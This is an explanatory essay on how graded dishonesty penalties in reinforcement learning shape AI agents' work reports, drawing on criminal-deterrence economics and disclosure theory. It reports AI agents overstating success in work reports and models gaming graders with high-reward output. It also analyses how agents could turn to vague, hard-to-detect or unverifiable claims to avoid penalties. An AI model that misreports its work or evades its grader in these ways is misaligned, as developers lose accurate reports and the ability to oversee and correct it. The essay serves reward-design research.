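# Graded penalties for AI dishonesty and the drift toward unverifiable claims

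## What an agent can report and how it is rewarded

Companies train AI agents partly by scoring what they do, which includes telling people how their work went. A graded penalty for dishonesty is a deduction from that score that grows with the seriousness of the falsehood. The penalty is meant to make agents lie less, but they can also avoid it without telling the truth, by speaking vaguely or saying nothing. Economists and criminologists studied this kind of evasion in people long before language models existed, and AI developers now face it in the rewards they design.

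Suppose a developer asks a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own) to repair a program that comes with 40 tests. When the agent stops work, 39 tests pass and one, which checks that users can log in, still fails. The agent can report "all 40 tests pass", which is false, or "39 pass, the login test fails". It can also write "the main problems are resolved", or describe the files it changed without mentioning the tests.

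In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them, or 37%. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the agent's own records contradicted it or if it went further than those records supported, so an unfaithful claim is not necessarily a lie, or even false. In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded, 69% overstated success. Developers rarely follow each step an agent takes, and an agent that resumes the job in a later session depends on the earlier report, so a bad report can do damage well after the conversation ends. When a user caught the problem, dealing with it took 4.3 more user turns on average.

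### Kinds of report

A report is what an agent says about its own work or the world, and it contains one or more claims. A claim is checkable if it is specific enough that an available test could show it to be false. "All 40 tests pass" is checkable because anyone with the program can run the tests. An admission is a true, checkable claim that reports the agent's own failure or error, such as "39 tests pass and the login test fails".

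"The main problems are resolved" is a vague claim, too loose for any available test to show it to be false. If the developer complains about the login page, the agent can answer that login was not one of the main problems. Saying nothing about the tests is an omission, because it leaves out something the reader would want to know. The agent could also abstain by openly declining to answer, as in "I don't know whether the tests pass". Abstention is honest only when it is true, so an agent that writes "I don't know" just after reading the test results has made a false claim about itself.

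Whether a claim is checkable under these definitions depends on the evidence available to the grader. A grader with a security team and a week could check "the login page is secure", but a grader with only the 40 tests could not refute it. Under the second grader, the agent risks no more by writing that claim than by writing "the main problems are resolved".

A lie is a claim that the speaker believes to be false, while a false claim made in good faith is an error. Whether "all 40 tests pass" would be a lie or an error depends on what happened earlier. If the log shows that the agent ran the full set and received the login failure, it is hard to believe that the agent made the claim in good faith. If the agent ran a command that silently skipped the login test, it may simply have been wrong. Yang and colleagues describe a case that is harder to classify. An agent repairing a database added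 some code and announced that the code "ensures tables exist". The agent re-examined its routine only after the user restarted the server and got the same errors. It found that the routine discarded every database instruction because each one began with a comment. The agent had made the edit and may not have known that it didn't work, but it claimed success without establishing it.

Philosophers call assertion without regard to truth "bullshit". *Liar!* (Webber, 2013) argues that people have good reason to condemn lying more strongly than bullshit, and bullshit more strongly than misleading, because these forms of deception damage a speaker's credibility in different ways. Suppose the agent had written only "39 tests pass", which is true but misleads by omission. A developer who finds out can still rely on what the agent states outright, and will learn to ask about what it leaves unsaid.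 If the agent had written "all 40 tests pass", the developer could not rely on its outright statements either. Webber's ranking gives some support to a graded penalty, but a penalty graded this way punishes the agent less for a misleading truth than for a lie or bullshit.

Honest uncertainty can look like vagueness, but it can be checked against outcomes. A single failure would not refute the claim "I am 70% sure that the login fix works", but over 100 such claims, about 70 should turn out true. If only 40 do, chance can hardly explain the gap. "There may be some remaining issues" is a vague statement that no number of outcomes would count against. A grader who punishes both kinds of statement as hedging, or excuses both as modesty, gives the agent no incentive to make the first kind, which is more useful.

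### How reinforcement learning turns a score into behaviour

A language model writes by selecting each piece of text from many candidates, each with its own probability, so the same request can produce different reports. Reinforcement learning (RL) changes those probabilities. The agent attempts a task many times, and a grader, which may be a person, another model or a program that runs tests, gives each attempt a numerical score. Training then adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Over many rounds, whatever tended to go with a high score becomes the agent's usual behaviour. The score doesn't include the reason for it, so if a report scored well because it sounded confident, training makes the agent more likely to sound confident in later reports.

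Many training methods judge whether a reward is high or low by comparing it with the average for the same task. Imagine four attempts: one accurate, specific report that earns 1, two vague reports that earn 0, and one false report that the grader catches and penalizes by 5 points. The average is −1, so the vague reports are above average and training makes them more likely. If the penalty had been 1 point, the average would have been 0, and the probability of the vague reports would have stayed roughly the same. The example doesn't prove that harsh penalties cause vagueness, because the accurate report gains more than the vague ones in both cases, and the agent's expected reward for each kind of report depends on several other quantities. But it shows how pressure toward vagueness can arise, since probabilities add up to one and any probability the false report loses is redistributed to other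 reports.

The penalty size, λ, is the reward the agent loses when the grader finds a claim false, on a scale where a correct claim earns 1. The detection rate, d, is the chance that the grader finds a false claim to be false. The average deduction per false claim is d times λ, so with a penalty of 4 and a detection rate of one half, the agent loses an average of 2 points per false claim. If d is zero, λ has no effect. A grader who believes a false claim such as "all 40 tests pass" also gives the agent the full point for it, and training then makes the lie more common.

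Something close to this has already happened. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict the output of software tools, which learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions. Its scores from the judging model rose without any gain in accuracy. They also mention SALMON, an assistant that began ending its answers by rating them as helpful or perfect, until its developers added a principle against judging its own performance.

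How high d can go depends on the claim and on the records the grader has. A grader who reruns the tests can bring d close to 1 for the claim "all 40 tests pass". For claims about what an agent did and found over a long session, Yang and colleagues built a detector that picks out the checkable claims in a report and compares them with the log of the work. On 419 reports it reached 93% on macro-F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. This was about 13 points better than asking the same model to look for unfaithful claims. But a detector of this design has little to compare when a report contains few checkable claims. The logs can also be inadequate. The researchers could not classify 56 of the 395 claims that users had disputed and agents had conceded, because the logs did not establish the state of the work. When λ is large, false alarms deserve as much attention as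 misses, since each one heavily penalizes a specific, true claim.

### The dispute over stricter standards

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) argues that AI systems should be held to higher standards of truth than people. Societies restrain human lying partly by asking whether the speaker meant to deceive and partly by holding individuals liable. Neither method transfers easily to AI systems, which might tell tailored falsehoods to millions of people. Strict standards should also have fewer drawbacks for AI systems than for people. AI systems may be able to meet standards that people could not, evaluators can monitor them more closely and automate much of the checking, and their freedom to lie seems less worth protecting. The paper suggests that harsh punishment for lying may be more acceptable for AI systems for similar reasons.

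Evans and colleagues proposed a standard that forbids negligent falsehoods, meaning statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Applying it doesn't require deciding what the system believed. A rule against insincerity alone would also favour systems that sincerely believe whatever is convenient. Under the proposed standard, a false report that "All 40 tests pass" would be negligent even if the agent hadn't looked at the results, because it could have looked. They wanted sanctions to rise with the severity of the falsehood. For questions that evaluators cannot settle, they suggested treating overconfident statements as negligent and allowing sufficiently unconfident ones. Much of their paper concerns laws and certifying bodies, and a deduction in training is narrower than either, though they did name RL among the ways to build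 truthful systems.

Critics of the proposal argue that a rule against explicit falsehoods leaves every other way of misleading people open, and an agent that gains by misleading can use those ways more. If those ways work well enough, removing most of the agent's methods will not remove most of the deception. Trust may make matters worse, because developers who learn that their agent never misstates a test result may stop asking what "the main problems" were. Readers also draw conclusions from silence and low confidence. If a capable agent always mentions failing tests, they will take a report that mentions none as good news. Evans and colleagues allowed unconfident statements so that honest systems could discuss unsettled questions, but an evasive system could exploit the same allowance.

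Another criticism is that a penalty graded by how false a claim is can move an agent towards falsehoods that are smaller, harder to notice and no less harmful. Suppose an agent can make a large misstatement or a small one, each with the same small initial probability p. Both do the same expected harm because readers spot the large one more easily, and halving the chance of one doubles the chance of the other. If the penalty is 4 for the large misstatement and 1 for the small one, the expected penalty is 4p + p, or 5p. The agent can cut this to 4p by halving the chance of the large misstatement to p/2 and doubling the chance of the small one to 2p. The expected number of misstatements then rises from 2p to 2.5p, and expected harm rises by a quarter. The argument's supporters admit that the numbers are contrived, but the criticism doesn't depend on these exact values. Grading by harm would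 avoid the problem, but someone would have to trace what each statement led to, which is the expensive inquiry that Evans and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

These criticisms are strongest where the agent has something to gain by misleading, as a coding agent does whenever its grader rewards reported success. Where false claims are mostly careless, as the one about the database repair may have been, a penalty could remove many of them without pushing the agent toward unverifiable claims. Critics also concede that even a low detection rate could deter false claims within the standard's scope if the penalty were large enough. They describe a possible effect but don't measure how often it occurs.

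One answer is to widen the standard to cover evasion as well. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how its model Claude should behave, sets a standard of honesty "substantially higher" than the one in many accounts of human ethics, and rules out even white lies about unwanted gifts. It says Claude should convey no more and no less confidence than it has, and volunteer information that a user would want. Another passage, which the forum post *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* repeats, counts deliberately vague answers as a breach of honesty when the aim is to placate people or avoid controversy. In principle, that covers "the main problems are resolved". But a training reward still needs a grader who can tell deliberate vagueness from a sensible summary, and running the 40 tests will not show which of the two a report is.

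Raising λ for a coding agent that has been writing "all 40 tests pass" should make it write that sentence less often, if the grader can run the tests. The agent might instead write that the login test fails, or that the main problems are resolved.

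## Marginal deterrence and its record in criminal sentencing

A developer who wants fewer false reports can check more of them or raise the penalty λ. Every check costs money, while raising λ only means changing a number in the scoring program, so the developer has an incentive to check rarely and punish severely. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an economics essay first published in 1968, analysed the same trade-off between policing and sentencing and favoured rare, severe penalties.

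### Becker's argument and Stigler's reply

In Becker's model, a person commits a crime if they expect to gain more from it than from staying honest, after allowing for the chance of punishment. Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, set out a simple version in which a policymaker keeps the average sentence per crime constant but varies the chance of prison and the length of the term. A 50% chance of two years in prison and a 10% chance of ten years both average one year. If each additional year is harder to bear than the one before, the ten-year threat deters more people. It also requires less police work, and fewer people end up in prison because fewer offend.

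The same arithmetic applies to an agent that responds only to its average score. If the penalty is 8 points and the detection rate is 0.5, the agent loses an average of 4 points per false claim. The average loss is the same with a penalty of 80 and a detection rate of 0.05, which the grader might achieve by checking a tenth as many reports.

Becker's conclusion holds when people choose only whether to commit a single offence. The economist George Stigler replied in 1970 that offenders also choose how serious an offence to commit. A thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 might as well steal $5,000, and someone who faces execution for a minor assault has nothing more to fear for a murder. Stigler used the term marginal deterrence for the effect of punishing worse offences more heavily. Iyengar (2008), in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, contrasts the two economists' aims.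 Becker's system deters the most crimes for a given cost, and grading the penalties may mean that it deters fewer. Stigler wanted people who do more harm to face heavier penalties.

For a grader of reports, Stigler's point becomes a condition on two penalties. Suppose the grader catches a small lie and a large lie at the same rate, d. An agent that is going to lie will choose the small one if the expected penalty rises from the small lie to the large one by more than the gain does:

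d × (penalty for the large lie − penalty for the small lie) > gain from the large lie − gain from the small lie

Suppose an agent can hide one failing test and score 5 points more than it would with an honest report, or invent the results of an entire test run and score 6 points more. The grader catches either lie half the time.

| | Small lie | Large lie |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over an honest report | 5 | 6 |
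| Left after a flat penalty of 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Left after penalties of 4 and 8 | 3 | 2 |

The agent invents the test run under the flat penalty but hides the single failure under the graded one. This is because, with graded penalties, inventing the run gains the agent only 1 point more than hiding the failure but raises the expected penalty by 2 points.

But a graded penalty can also lead to lies that a flat penalty would deter. Suppose another agent would gain only 3 points from either lie. Under the flat penalty, lying would leave it 1 point worse off than honesty, so it reports the failing test. Under the graded penalty, the small lie would leave it 1 point better off, so it tells that lie. Whether grading benefits the developer overall depends on how many agents or tasks are of each type. If a large lie does ten times the harm of a small one, each switch from a large lie to a small one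 prevents enough harm to offset nine new small lies.

### When grading is worth its cost

With a flat penalty of 13 in the same example, either lie would bring an average penalty of 6.5 points, so neither would be worth telling. Grading would then be unnecessary, and lowering the penalty for the small lie could only bring some small lies back. In 1998, the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued for grading because it can at least steer people who offend anyway toward less harmful acts.

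Dilip Mookherjee and I.P.L. Png built the most general model of the problem in 1994. *Marginal deterrence at work* (Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo, 2019) summarizes it. In the model, people differ in how much they gain from offending, the authorities catch all offences at the same rate, and punishment has a maximum. Under these conditions, the best penalties rise with the severity of the act. The maximum is essential, because with unlimited penalties the authorities could produce any pattern of deterrence while catching almost nobody. The differences between people also matter, because if everyone gained the same amount from each act, the best policy would be to permit acts up to some level of harm and impose the maximum penalty on all acts above it, much as Becker proposed.

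A training reward probably meets both conditions. The same agent has more to gain from lying on some tasks than on others, and false alarms limit how large λ can be in practice.

Mookherjee and Png's model implies that when offences become harder to detect, the penalty for a lesser offence may have to fall. The natural response is to raise every penalty, but if the worst offence already carries the maximum, raising the lesser penalty narrows the gap between them. In the example, let 8 be the ceiling and let the detection rate fall from 0.5 to 0.2. Penalties of 4 and 8 now leave the agent 4.2 points for the small lie and 4.4 for the large one, so it goes back to inventing test runs. To satisfy the condition again, the penalties must differ by more than 5, which means cutting the small lie's penalty below 3.

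### Three-strikes laws and homicide

American sentencing reforms of the 1990s came close to the flat penalties that Stigler warned about. Between 1993 and 1995, 24 states passed or strengthened "three strikes" laws. Most of these laws required a life sentence, with no release for at least 25 years, on a third conviction for a serious violent crime. The average sentence for people who entered prison for murder in 1992 was about 23.5 years. A robber with two strikes therefore faced little extra punishment for killing a witness.

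Marvell and Moody (2001), in *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, suspected that a few robbers would kill witnesses to avoid prison. Shavell had objected in 1992 that such reasoning assumes the lesser and the greater crime carry the same risk of capture. Police cleared 66% of murders in 1997 but only 26% of reported robberies, so killing a witness is usually a bad way to avoid prison. Marvell and Moody replied that even a rare response would be enough to raise homicides substantially. There were about six homicides for every thousand other violent crimes, so if the law turned just one in a thousand of those crimes into a killing, homicides would rise by about 17%.

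They then compared homicide rates in all 50 states from 1970 to 1998. Their regressions controlled for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes from year to year, the age of the population, economic conditions, the number of prisoners and the homicide rate in the two previous years. Three-strikes laws were associated with 10–12% more homicides in the short run, or about 1,400 extra deaths a year across the 24 states, and 23–29% more in the long run.

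The long-run figure is an extrapolation. Each year's homicide rate depends partly on the rates of earlier years, so the effect of a lasting upward influence builds over time. In one version of the regression, the carry-over from the two previous years is 0.66, and dividing the short-run effect of 0.10 by the remaining 0.34 gives 29%. When the data ended, the oldest of these laws had been in force for about five years, and several for only three.

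The short-run estimate is better supported. The corresponding estimates were only 0–1% for all other reported crime and 1–2% for other violent crime, whereas those crimes should also have risen if three-strikes states had simply been getting more lawless. The effect remained after allowing for separate trends in each state, although homicide had already been growing faster in the three-strikes states before the laws. It rose 4.4% there between 1990 and 1993 and fell 2% elsewhere. Part of the contrast between the two groups of states comes from New York, which had no such law and saw its homicides fall by 62% in five years. Allowing for New York separately reduces the short-run estimate to 7–8%.

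California is the hardest case to reconcile with the theory. Its law was the harshest, because any felony could count as the third strike, and its courts had sentenced 4,468 people under it by July 1998, while most other states had barely used theirs. Yet California's estimated change in homicide was between a 3% fall and a 3% rise, the smallest of any state across both versions of the regression. Marvell and Moody suggested that criminals elsewhere feared laws that prosecutors seldom applied, and that in California deterrence and imprisonment offset the extra killings. Both explanations could be true, but the study only makes the effect plausible, because these explanations let both a large rise under a rarely used law and no rise under a heavily used one count as support, and because state totals can't show whether any particular killer was silencing a witness.

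### California's arrest records

Iyengar looked for the same flattening within California, using records of people arrested in Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego between 1990 and 1999. On a second strike, the law doubled the sentence for any felony, so serious crimes still carried longer sentences than minor ones. On a third, it imposed at least 25 years to life for any felony, so a theft could carry the same sentence as an armed robbery. By Stigler's argument, such a change should reduce the number of crimes but increase the proportion that are serious.

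To isolate the effect, Iyengar compared people who had committed the same crimes in a different order. Burglary could start a person's strike count but theft could not, so on Iyengar's reading of the law, a burglary followed by a theft made two strikes, while a theft followed by a burglary made one. Comparing such people before and after 1994, Iyengar estimated that reoffending fell by 20% among those facing a second strike and 28% among those facing a third. People facing a third strike who did reoffend were 9 percentage points more likely to commit a violent crime. Robbery made up a larger share of their offences, and burglary and theft a smaller share. Murder became less common, which is the opposite of what Marvell and Moody's theory predicts, though Iyengar noted that premeditated murder could still bring the death penalty and so carried a heavier penalty than robbery.

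Even taken at face value, these numbers do not show that people switched to worse crimes. If 20 of 100 offences are violent and a law deters 40 of the other 80, the violent share rises from 20% to 33% although nobody has become more violent. Iyengar acknowledged this possibility and found no systematic way to exclude it, but offered some evidence of switching. For example, a larger share of rapes after 1994 came with a lesser charge of burglary or theft, so some burglars may have gone further than before. Iyengar's totals are also more favourable to the law than the paper's title suggests. They imply 74,000 fewer violent crimes a year because people stopped offending and 21,000 more because offenders escalated, a net fall of 53,000. A developer who tracked only the share of large lies among those a grader caught could make the same mistake, and would do better to count large lies per thousand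 reports.

David Roodman, who reanalysed several sentencing studies for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, concluded in *Deterrence Is De Minimis* (2017) that Iyengar had misread the statute. On his reading, only serious or violent felonies count as strikes, in whatever order they occur. The burglar who later stole and the thief who later burgled therefore each had one strike and faced the same sentence for their next crime. If he is right, the study's estimates are not evidence for or against marginal deterrence.

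In 2007, the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared two groups of people who had been tried for two strikeable offences. One group had been convicted of two strikeable offences, and the other of one strikeable offence and one lesser crime. They argued that chance largely decided who fell in which group. Felony arrests were 17–20% lower among the people with two strikes, for whom the next felony could mean 25 years to life. This tests whether a severe penalty deters people from offending at all, not whether those who do offend choose a worse crime.

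Roodman obtained their data and found two things that weaken the result. People with two strikes had started out with fewer past arrests than the comparison group, an average of 7.57 against 8.53, so they might have had fewer later arrests under any law. The fall was also largely confined to drug offences, with essentially no difference between the groups in the violent and property crimes that the FBI uses for its national crime rate. It would be odd if the threat of life in prison discouraged drug dealing but not the thefts that pay for drugs. Roodman thought it more likely that the two groups had differed from the start.

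### Steeper sentences and milder crimes

If flat penalties encourage worse crimes, crimes should be milder where penalties rise steeply with severity. Crinò and colleagues test this directly only in an earlier version of their paper, *Marginal Deterrence at Work* (Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo, 2017). They used a survey of 7,963 inmates of American prisons and placed each inmate's crime on the 43-level scale in the federal sentencing guidelines, where unarmed robbery is level 21 and first-degree murder is level 43. For each state with enough inmates, they estimated how quickly sentences lengthen as crimes get worse. The average increase was 2.1% per level.

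Among states whose sentences were steeper than the median, an increase in steepness of one standard deviation (a typical difference between states) was associated with an 8.6% lower average offence level. There was no significant relationship among the flatter half.

Stigler's argument predicts this pattern, but the evidence is a correlation across a few dozen states. The sample also includes only people with sentences of a definite length, which excludes anyone serving life or awaiting execution. If a state punishes its worst crimes with life sentences, those criminals are missing from its average, and its inmates look milder as a result. The version published in 2019 does not include the test among its additional results or mention the finding in its abstract or conclusion.

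The published version examines whether American states set sentences as Mookherjee and Png's model recommends. Crinò and colleagues found that sentences for the same type of crime were 19% longer in states with the death penalty, which they used as a measure of the maximum punishment. Sentences were also longer where police wages were lower and detection therefore cheaper. Both differences grew with the seriousness of the crime and were larger in states with more unequal incomes, a rough stand-in for differences in what people gain from crime. These results describe the choices of legislators and judges. They don't show whether offenders respond to the gradient at all, which a developer would need to know.

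### Certainty against severity

Becker's proposal also assumes that a small chance of a long sentence deters at least as well as a large chance of a short one. Durlauf and Nagin reviewed the evidence and concluded otherwise. They found substantial evidence that people respond to the certainty of punishment, but little that they respond to its severity. More police on the streets consistently went with less crime, presumably because police make arrest more likely. Durlauf and Nagin suggested moving money from prisons to policing and considered laws like California's hard to justify as deterrents, though they called these conclusions tentative.

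Early studies suggesting that more certain punishment reduces crime were unreliable. Researchers in the 1960s and 1970s measured certainty as prison admissions divided by recorded crimes, and compared it with recorded crimes per person. If the police in one state record too many crimes, its crime rate goes up and its measured certainty goes down. Such errors can make certainty seem to reduce crime even when it has no effect. Later researchers largely avoided this problem by studying sudden changes in policing, such as those that follow terror alerts.

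Roodman describes a case in which the certainty of punishment changed separately from its severity. In 1967 Britain made it a crime to drive with a blood alcohol level above a set limit. Deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights dropped noticeably, then began to rise again. The legal scholar H. Laurence Ross thought that publicity had led drivers to overestimate their chance of being caught, and that they gradually learned how likely it really was. In 1970 the police gave one breath test for every two million miles driven.

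Roodman wrote that, at current levels, making prison terms "longer or more likely hardly deters crime". This conflicts with Durlauf and Nagin less than it may seem to, because their evidence that more certain punishment deters crime comes mainly from policing, which raises the chance of arrest, whereas most of Roodman's concerns the threat of prison after an arrest.

Severity does seem to have mattered in at least one case. In 2006 Italy released about 22,000 prisoners early, on the condition that anyone who committed another serious crime within five years would serve the rest of the old sentence as well as the new one. Over the next seven months, each extra month of suspended sentence reduced the chance of a return to prison by 0.16 percentage points. People with more time suspended had also spent less time in Italy's overcrowded prisons, which could explain some of the difference, but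 Roodman thought deterrence was the more likely cause. These former prisoners knew exactly what penalty they faced, which few potential offenders do.

An agent in training is in some ways more like the Italian prisoners than the British drivers. It doesn't have to hear about a penalty, believe in it or care about what happens in 20 years, because the deduction goes straight into the score that training uses. Severity could therefore work better on agents than it has on criminals. But rare detection causes a problem in training that Becker's model doesn't include, because an agent can't respond to a deduction it has never received. With a detection rate of 0.01, there is about a 60% chance that the grader catches none of an agent's first 50 false reports, and if it accepts them as true, training reinforces all 50. The case for raising d before λ is therefore stronger for a training penalty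 than the averages suggest. Experiments that vary the fine people face for a lie provide better evidence on severity than any of these sentencing studies, because the experimenter can assign the fines at random.

### The size of a lie and the chance of detection

In the example of the small lie and the large one, both had the same detection rate, as in Mookherjee and Png's model. A real liar chooses both how large a lie to tell and how detectable to make it, and grading penalties by size affects only the choice of size.

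Criminals also choose which crime to commit and how hard to try to escape conviction, and a harsh penalty can affect either choice. The robber in Marvell and Moody's theory commits a worse crime to be harder to catch. Other offenders commit the same crime but try harder to escape conviction. Iyengar reports that the proportion of California cases decided by a jury rose by almost 10% after the three-strikes law. Lawyers and judges attributed much of the increase to defendants who faced a very long sentence with or without a plea bargain, and so saw little reason to plead guilty.

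Suppose the agent in the example has a third option, which is to claim falsely that it read through the login code carefully and found it sound. Reading leaves little trace in a log, so the grader would catch this lie only one time in ten. The developer finds the claim less impressive than a passing test, so it gains the agent 4 points, while hiding the failed test would gain 5. If the grader treats it as a small lie, the graded penalty leaves the agent 3.6 points on average, compared with 3 for hiding the failure. The flat penalty of 8 leaves it 3.2, compared with 2 for inventing the test run. The agent therefore picks the lie about reading the code under either penalty.

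Lower penalties for offenders who report themselves can influence this choice by giving them a reason to disclose the offense. A higher λ works against the developer, because the agent will give up more of its gain to make a claim that the grader is unlikely to catch. Cutting the detection rate from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the expected penalty for each lie by 0.4 × λ, which is 1.6 points when λ is 4 and 3.2 points when λ is 8.

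## How an agent chooses between a precise claim, a vague one, silence and admission

The lie about reading the login code had the highest expected reward because the grader would catch it only one time in ten. A vague claim is even safer for the agent, because its detection rate is zero and λ never applies to it. Whether the agent prefers vagueness to the truth then depends on the reward for each.

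### What each report is worth

Suppose the coding agent is considering the claim "the login fix works", which it thinks true with probability q. For an agent in training, q can also stand for the share of such claims that turn out to be true, since the score responds to outcomes and not to beliefs. A true claim earns 1, and so does a false one that the grader misses. With probability (1 − q)d the claim is false and the grader catches it, and the agent scores −λ. On average, the precise claim is worth:

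1 − (1 − q) × d × (1 + λ)

The last factor is 1 + λ because a caught agent loses the point it would have earned and pays the penalty as well.

The other options carry no such risk. A vague claim such as "the main problems are resolved" earns v for certain, where v depends on how successful the grader thinks the work was. Silence earns 0. An admission earns a, which the developer can set.

The simplest case is a quiz with an answer key. The grader catches every error, so d is 1, and the only alternative to answering is "I don't know", which scores 0. The precise claim is worth more than 0 only if q is above λ/(1 + λ). Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained models with this scoring rule at several values of the penalty λ. With λ at 1, an agent should answer if it is at least 50% sure. The threshold rises to 83% at λ = 5 and 95% at λ = 20. At λ = 0 the threshold is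 zero, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining.

A work report seldom resembles a quiz, because the grader misses some errors and a vague claim usually earns something. The agent then makes the precise claim only if q is at least 1 − (1 − v)/(d(1 + λ)). Let d be 0.5, v be 0.4 and a be 0.3. The precise claim is worth the following to agents with different degrees of confidence:

| λ | Knows it is false | 90% sure it is true | 99% sure it is true |
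|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 5 | −2.00 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 11 | −5.00 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| 20 | −9.50 | −0.05 | 0.90 |

The agent that is 90% sure does well with the precise claim at λ = 5. At λ = 11 it would do equally well by being vague, and at λ = 20 even silence beats the precise claim. For every ten precise claims the agent avoids making, the developer is spared one false report but loses nine true ones. The agent could instead write "I am 90% sure that the fix works", but a grader who treats that as hedging will give it only v.

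An agent that knows the claim is false stops lying once λ passes 0.2. It then writes "the main problems are resolved", because vagueness earns more (v = 0.4) than admitting the failure (a = 0.3). Raising λ further, even to 200, doesn't change this choice, because neither v nor a depends on λ. If the developer cut v to 0.2, the agent would admit the failure instead, but only once λ passed 0.4. The threshold would be higher because the best alternative to lying would earn 0.3 rather than 0.4.

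In this example, any λ between 0.2 and 11 stops the known lie and keeps the claim that is 90% likely to be true. But one penalty usually has to cover claims with very different detection rates. For vagueness to earn a higher expected reward than a lie that the grader catches only 2% of the time, λ must exceed 29. That is well above 11, so the agent no longer makes the 90% claim, even though the grader can check it much more easily. Improving detection only for precise claims does not avoid this. A detection rate of 1 with λ = 5 gives the agent the same choice as a rate of 0.5 with λ = 11, because d(1 + λ) is 6 in both cases.

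A penalty can still help by giving an unsure agent a reason to check. If the agent runs the login test before reporting, nine times in ten it can safely make the precise claim and earn 1 point, and otherwise it can make a vague one for 0.4. It averages 0.94 this way, compared with 0.70 for an unchecked claim at λ = 5, so the test is worth running if doing so uses up less than 0.24 points' worth of effort. Without a penalty, the agent would gain nothing from the test. The gain reaches 0.54 at λ = 11 and then stops rising, because above that point an agent that hasn't checked would be vague anyway.

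False alarms add to the incentive to be vague. If the grader wrongly rejects 3% of true claims, then above λ = 19 the agent does better with a vague claim than with a precise one it knows is true. Admissions can be checked too, so the grader can wrongly reject them. If it does so 3% of the time and applies the full penalty, an admission nominally worth 0.3 averages slightly less than 0 at λ = 10, and the agent would do better to say nothing. So when the grader is fallible, raising λ does shift the choice between admission and vagueness toward vagueness.

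### Why silence and vagueness might unravel

So far v has been fixed, but it depends on what a reader concludes from a vague claim, and a suspicious reader may conclude the worst. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, worked out how far this suspicion can go. Suppose a seller has a box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, but can say as little as they like. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more.

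The same reasoning applies to any group of sellers who all say the same thing. Buyers will pay each of them a price that reflects the whole group, so the seller with the best product gains by revealing it. The next best seller then has the same reason to reveal theirs, and so on until only the worst remains in the group. Economists call this unravelling.

Suppose the coding agent has 39 of 40 tests passing. If it writes "the main problems are resolved", a reader who assumes the worst will conclude that no tests pass. "39 pass, the login test fails" is then the most favorable report it can make without lying. In the payoff model, suspicion lowers v to the reward for the worst outcome that fits the agent's words, so admission becomes the better choice even though a has not changed. This argument only works if the agent doesn't lie, so on this view a very high λ helps. It would deter lying,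 while suspicion would remove the advantage of being vague or silent.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result with a salesman who can conceal any of several facts about a product but cannot misreport them. Milgrom also noticed a worse outcome, in which the buyer ignores every report, the salesman says nothing useful, and neither can gain by changing alone. He excluded it by requiring the buyer to act on any relevant report, even an unexpected one. A grader that gave all reports the same score would fail this requirement, and training on its scores would not favour precise reports.

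Both papers assume that checking costs nothing. Grossman justified this by arguing that an honest seller can guarantee any statement that anyone can verify, so buyers can treat a seller who refuses to do so as having said nothing. He excluded statements too vague to verify, such as a doctor's "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". He also showed that a warranty against breakdown can replace disclosure when nobody can check a product's quality directly, because buyers have reason to expect breakdowns if the seller offers only partial cover. A developer could copy the warranty by holding back part of the score until the program had run for a month.

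The reader also has to notice what is missing. Milgrom pointed out that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know". A developer who knows that there are 40 tests can see that a report covers only 30, but has no similar list of the problems an agent met during a long session. Milgrom also considered a buyer who could take in only a limited number of facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reported the most favourable facts, and the buyer correctly concluded that the rest were no better than the worst one reported, but learned nothing more about them.

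Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, list further obstacles that earlier economists found. Disclosure may be costly, and readers may be naive or may not know whether the sender has any information to disclose. To illustrate the last obstacle, suppose half of all agents could not run the tests because the server was down, and the other half have results spread evenly from 0 to 40 passes, with an average of 20. The developer scores each agent by the number of passes they expect from it, and cannot tell which silent agents have results. Agents with 16 passes or fewer then do best to keep quiet. Silent agents average about 16.5 passes, counting those that never ran the tests at 20, so an agent gains by reporting its results only if it has at least 17. About two-fifths of the agents with results hide them, even though no agent lies and the developer reasons correctly.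 Access to the agent's log would solve this particular problem, because the log shows whether the tests ran.

Unravelling also requires someone in every group to gain by distinguishing themselves from the rest. Ali and colleagues studied cases where nobody does. If a shopper proves to a monopolist exactly how much they would pay, the monopolist charges that amount, so the shopper gains nothing by full disclosure. Under the study's assumptions, outcomes ranging from silence to full disclosure can persist. An agent would be in a similar position if its developer responded to each admission of spare capacity by setting a harder task for the same reward.

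Good news can even count against the person who reports it. Harbaugh and To (2005) considered readers who have some information of their own about the sender. Among senders with a piece of good news, the weakest have the most to gain from reporting it, so reporting it can make a sender look weak. If a capable agent announces that "the program starts without crashing", a developer may wonder why it reported something so basic.

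The assumption that lying is impossible may matter less. In a model by Escudé (2023), a sender gathers information in secret and has a limited ability to misreport it. A reader who is as sceptical as possible still learns everything the sender discovered. But an agent that never ran the login test has no result for a sceptical reader to uncover.

Laboratory experiments can test whether human readers are suspicious enough for this to work. A developer using a model as the grader can at least instruct it to assume the worst, which lowers v directly. The example of the broken server suggests that this suspicion harms agents that are vague because they don't know.

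### Punishing literal untruth or punishing deception

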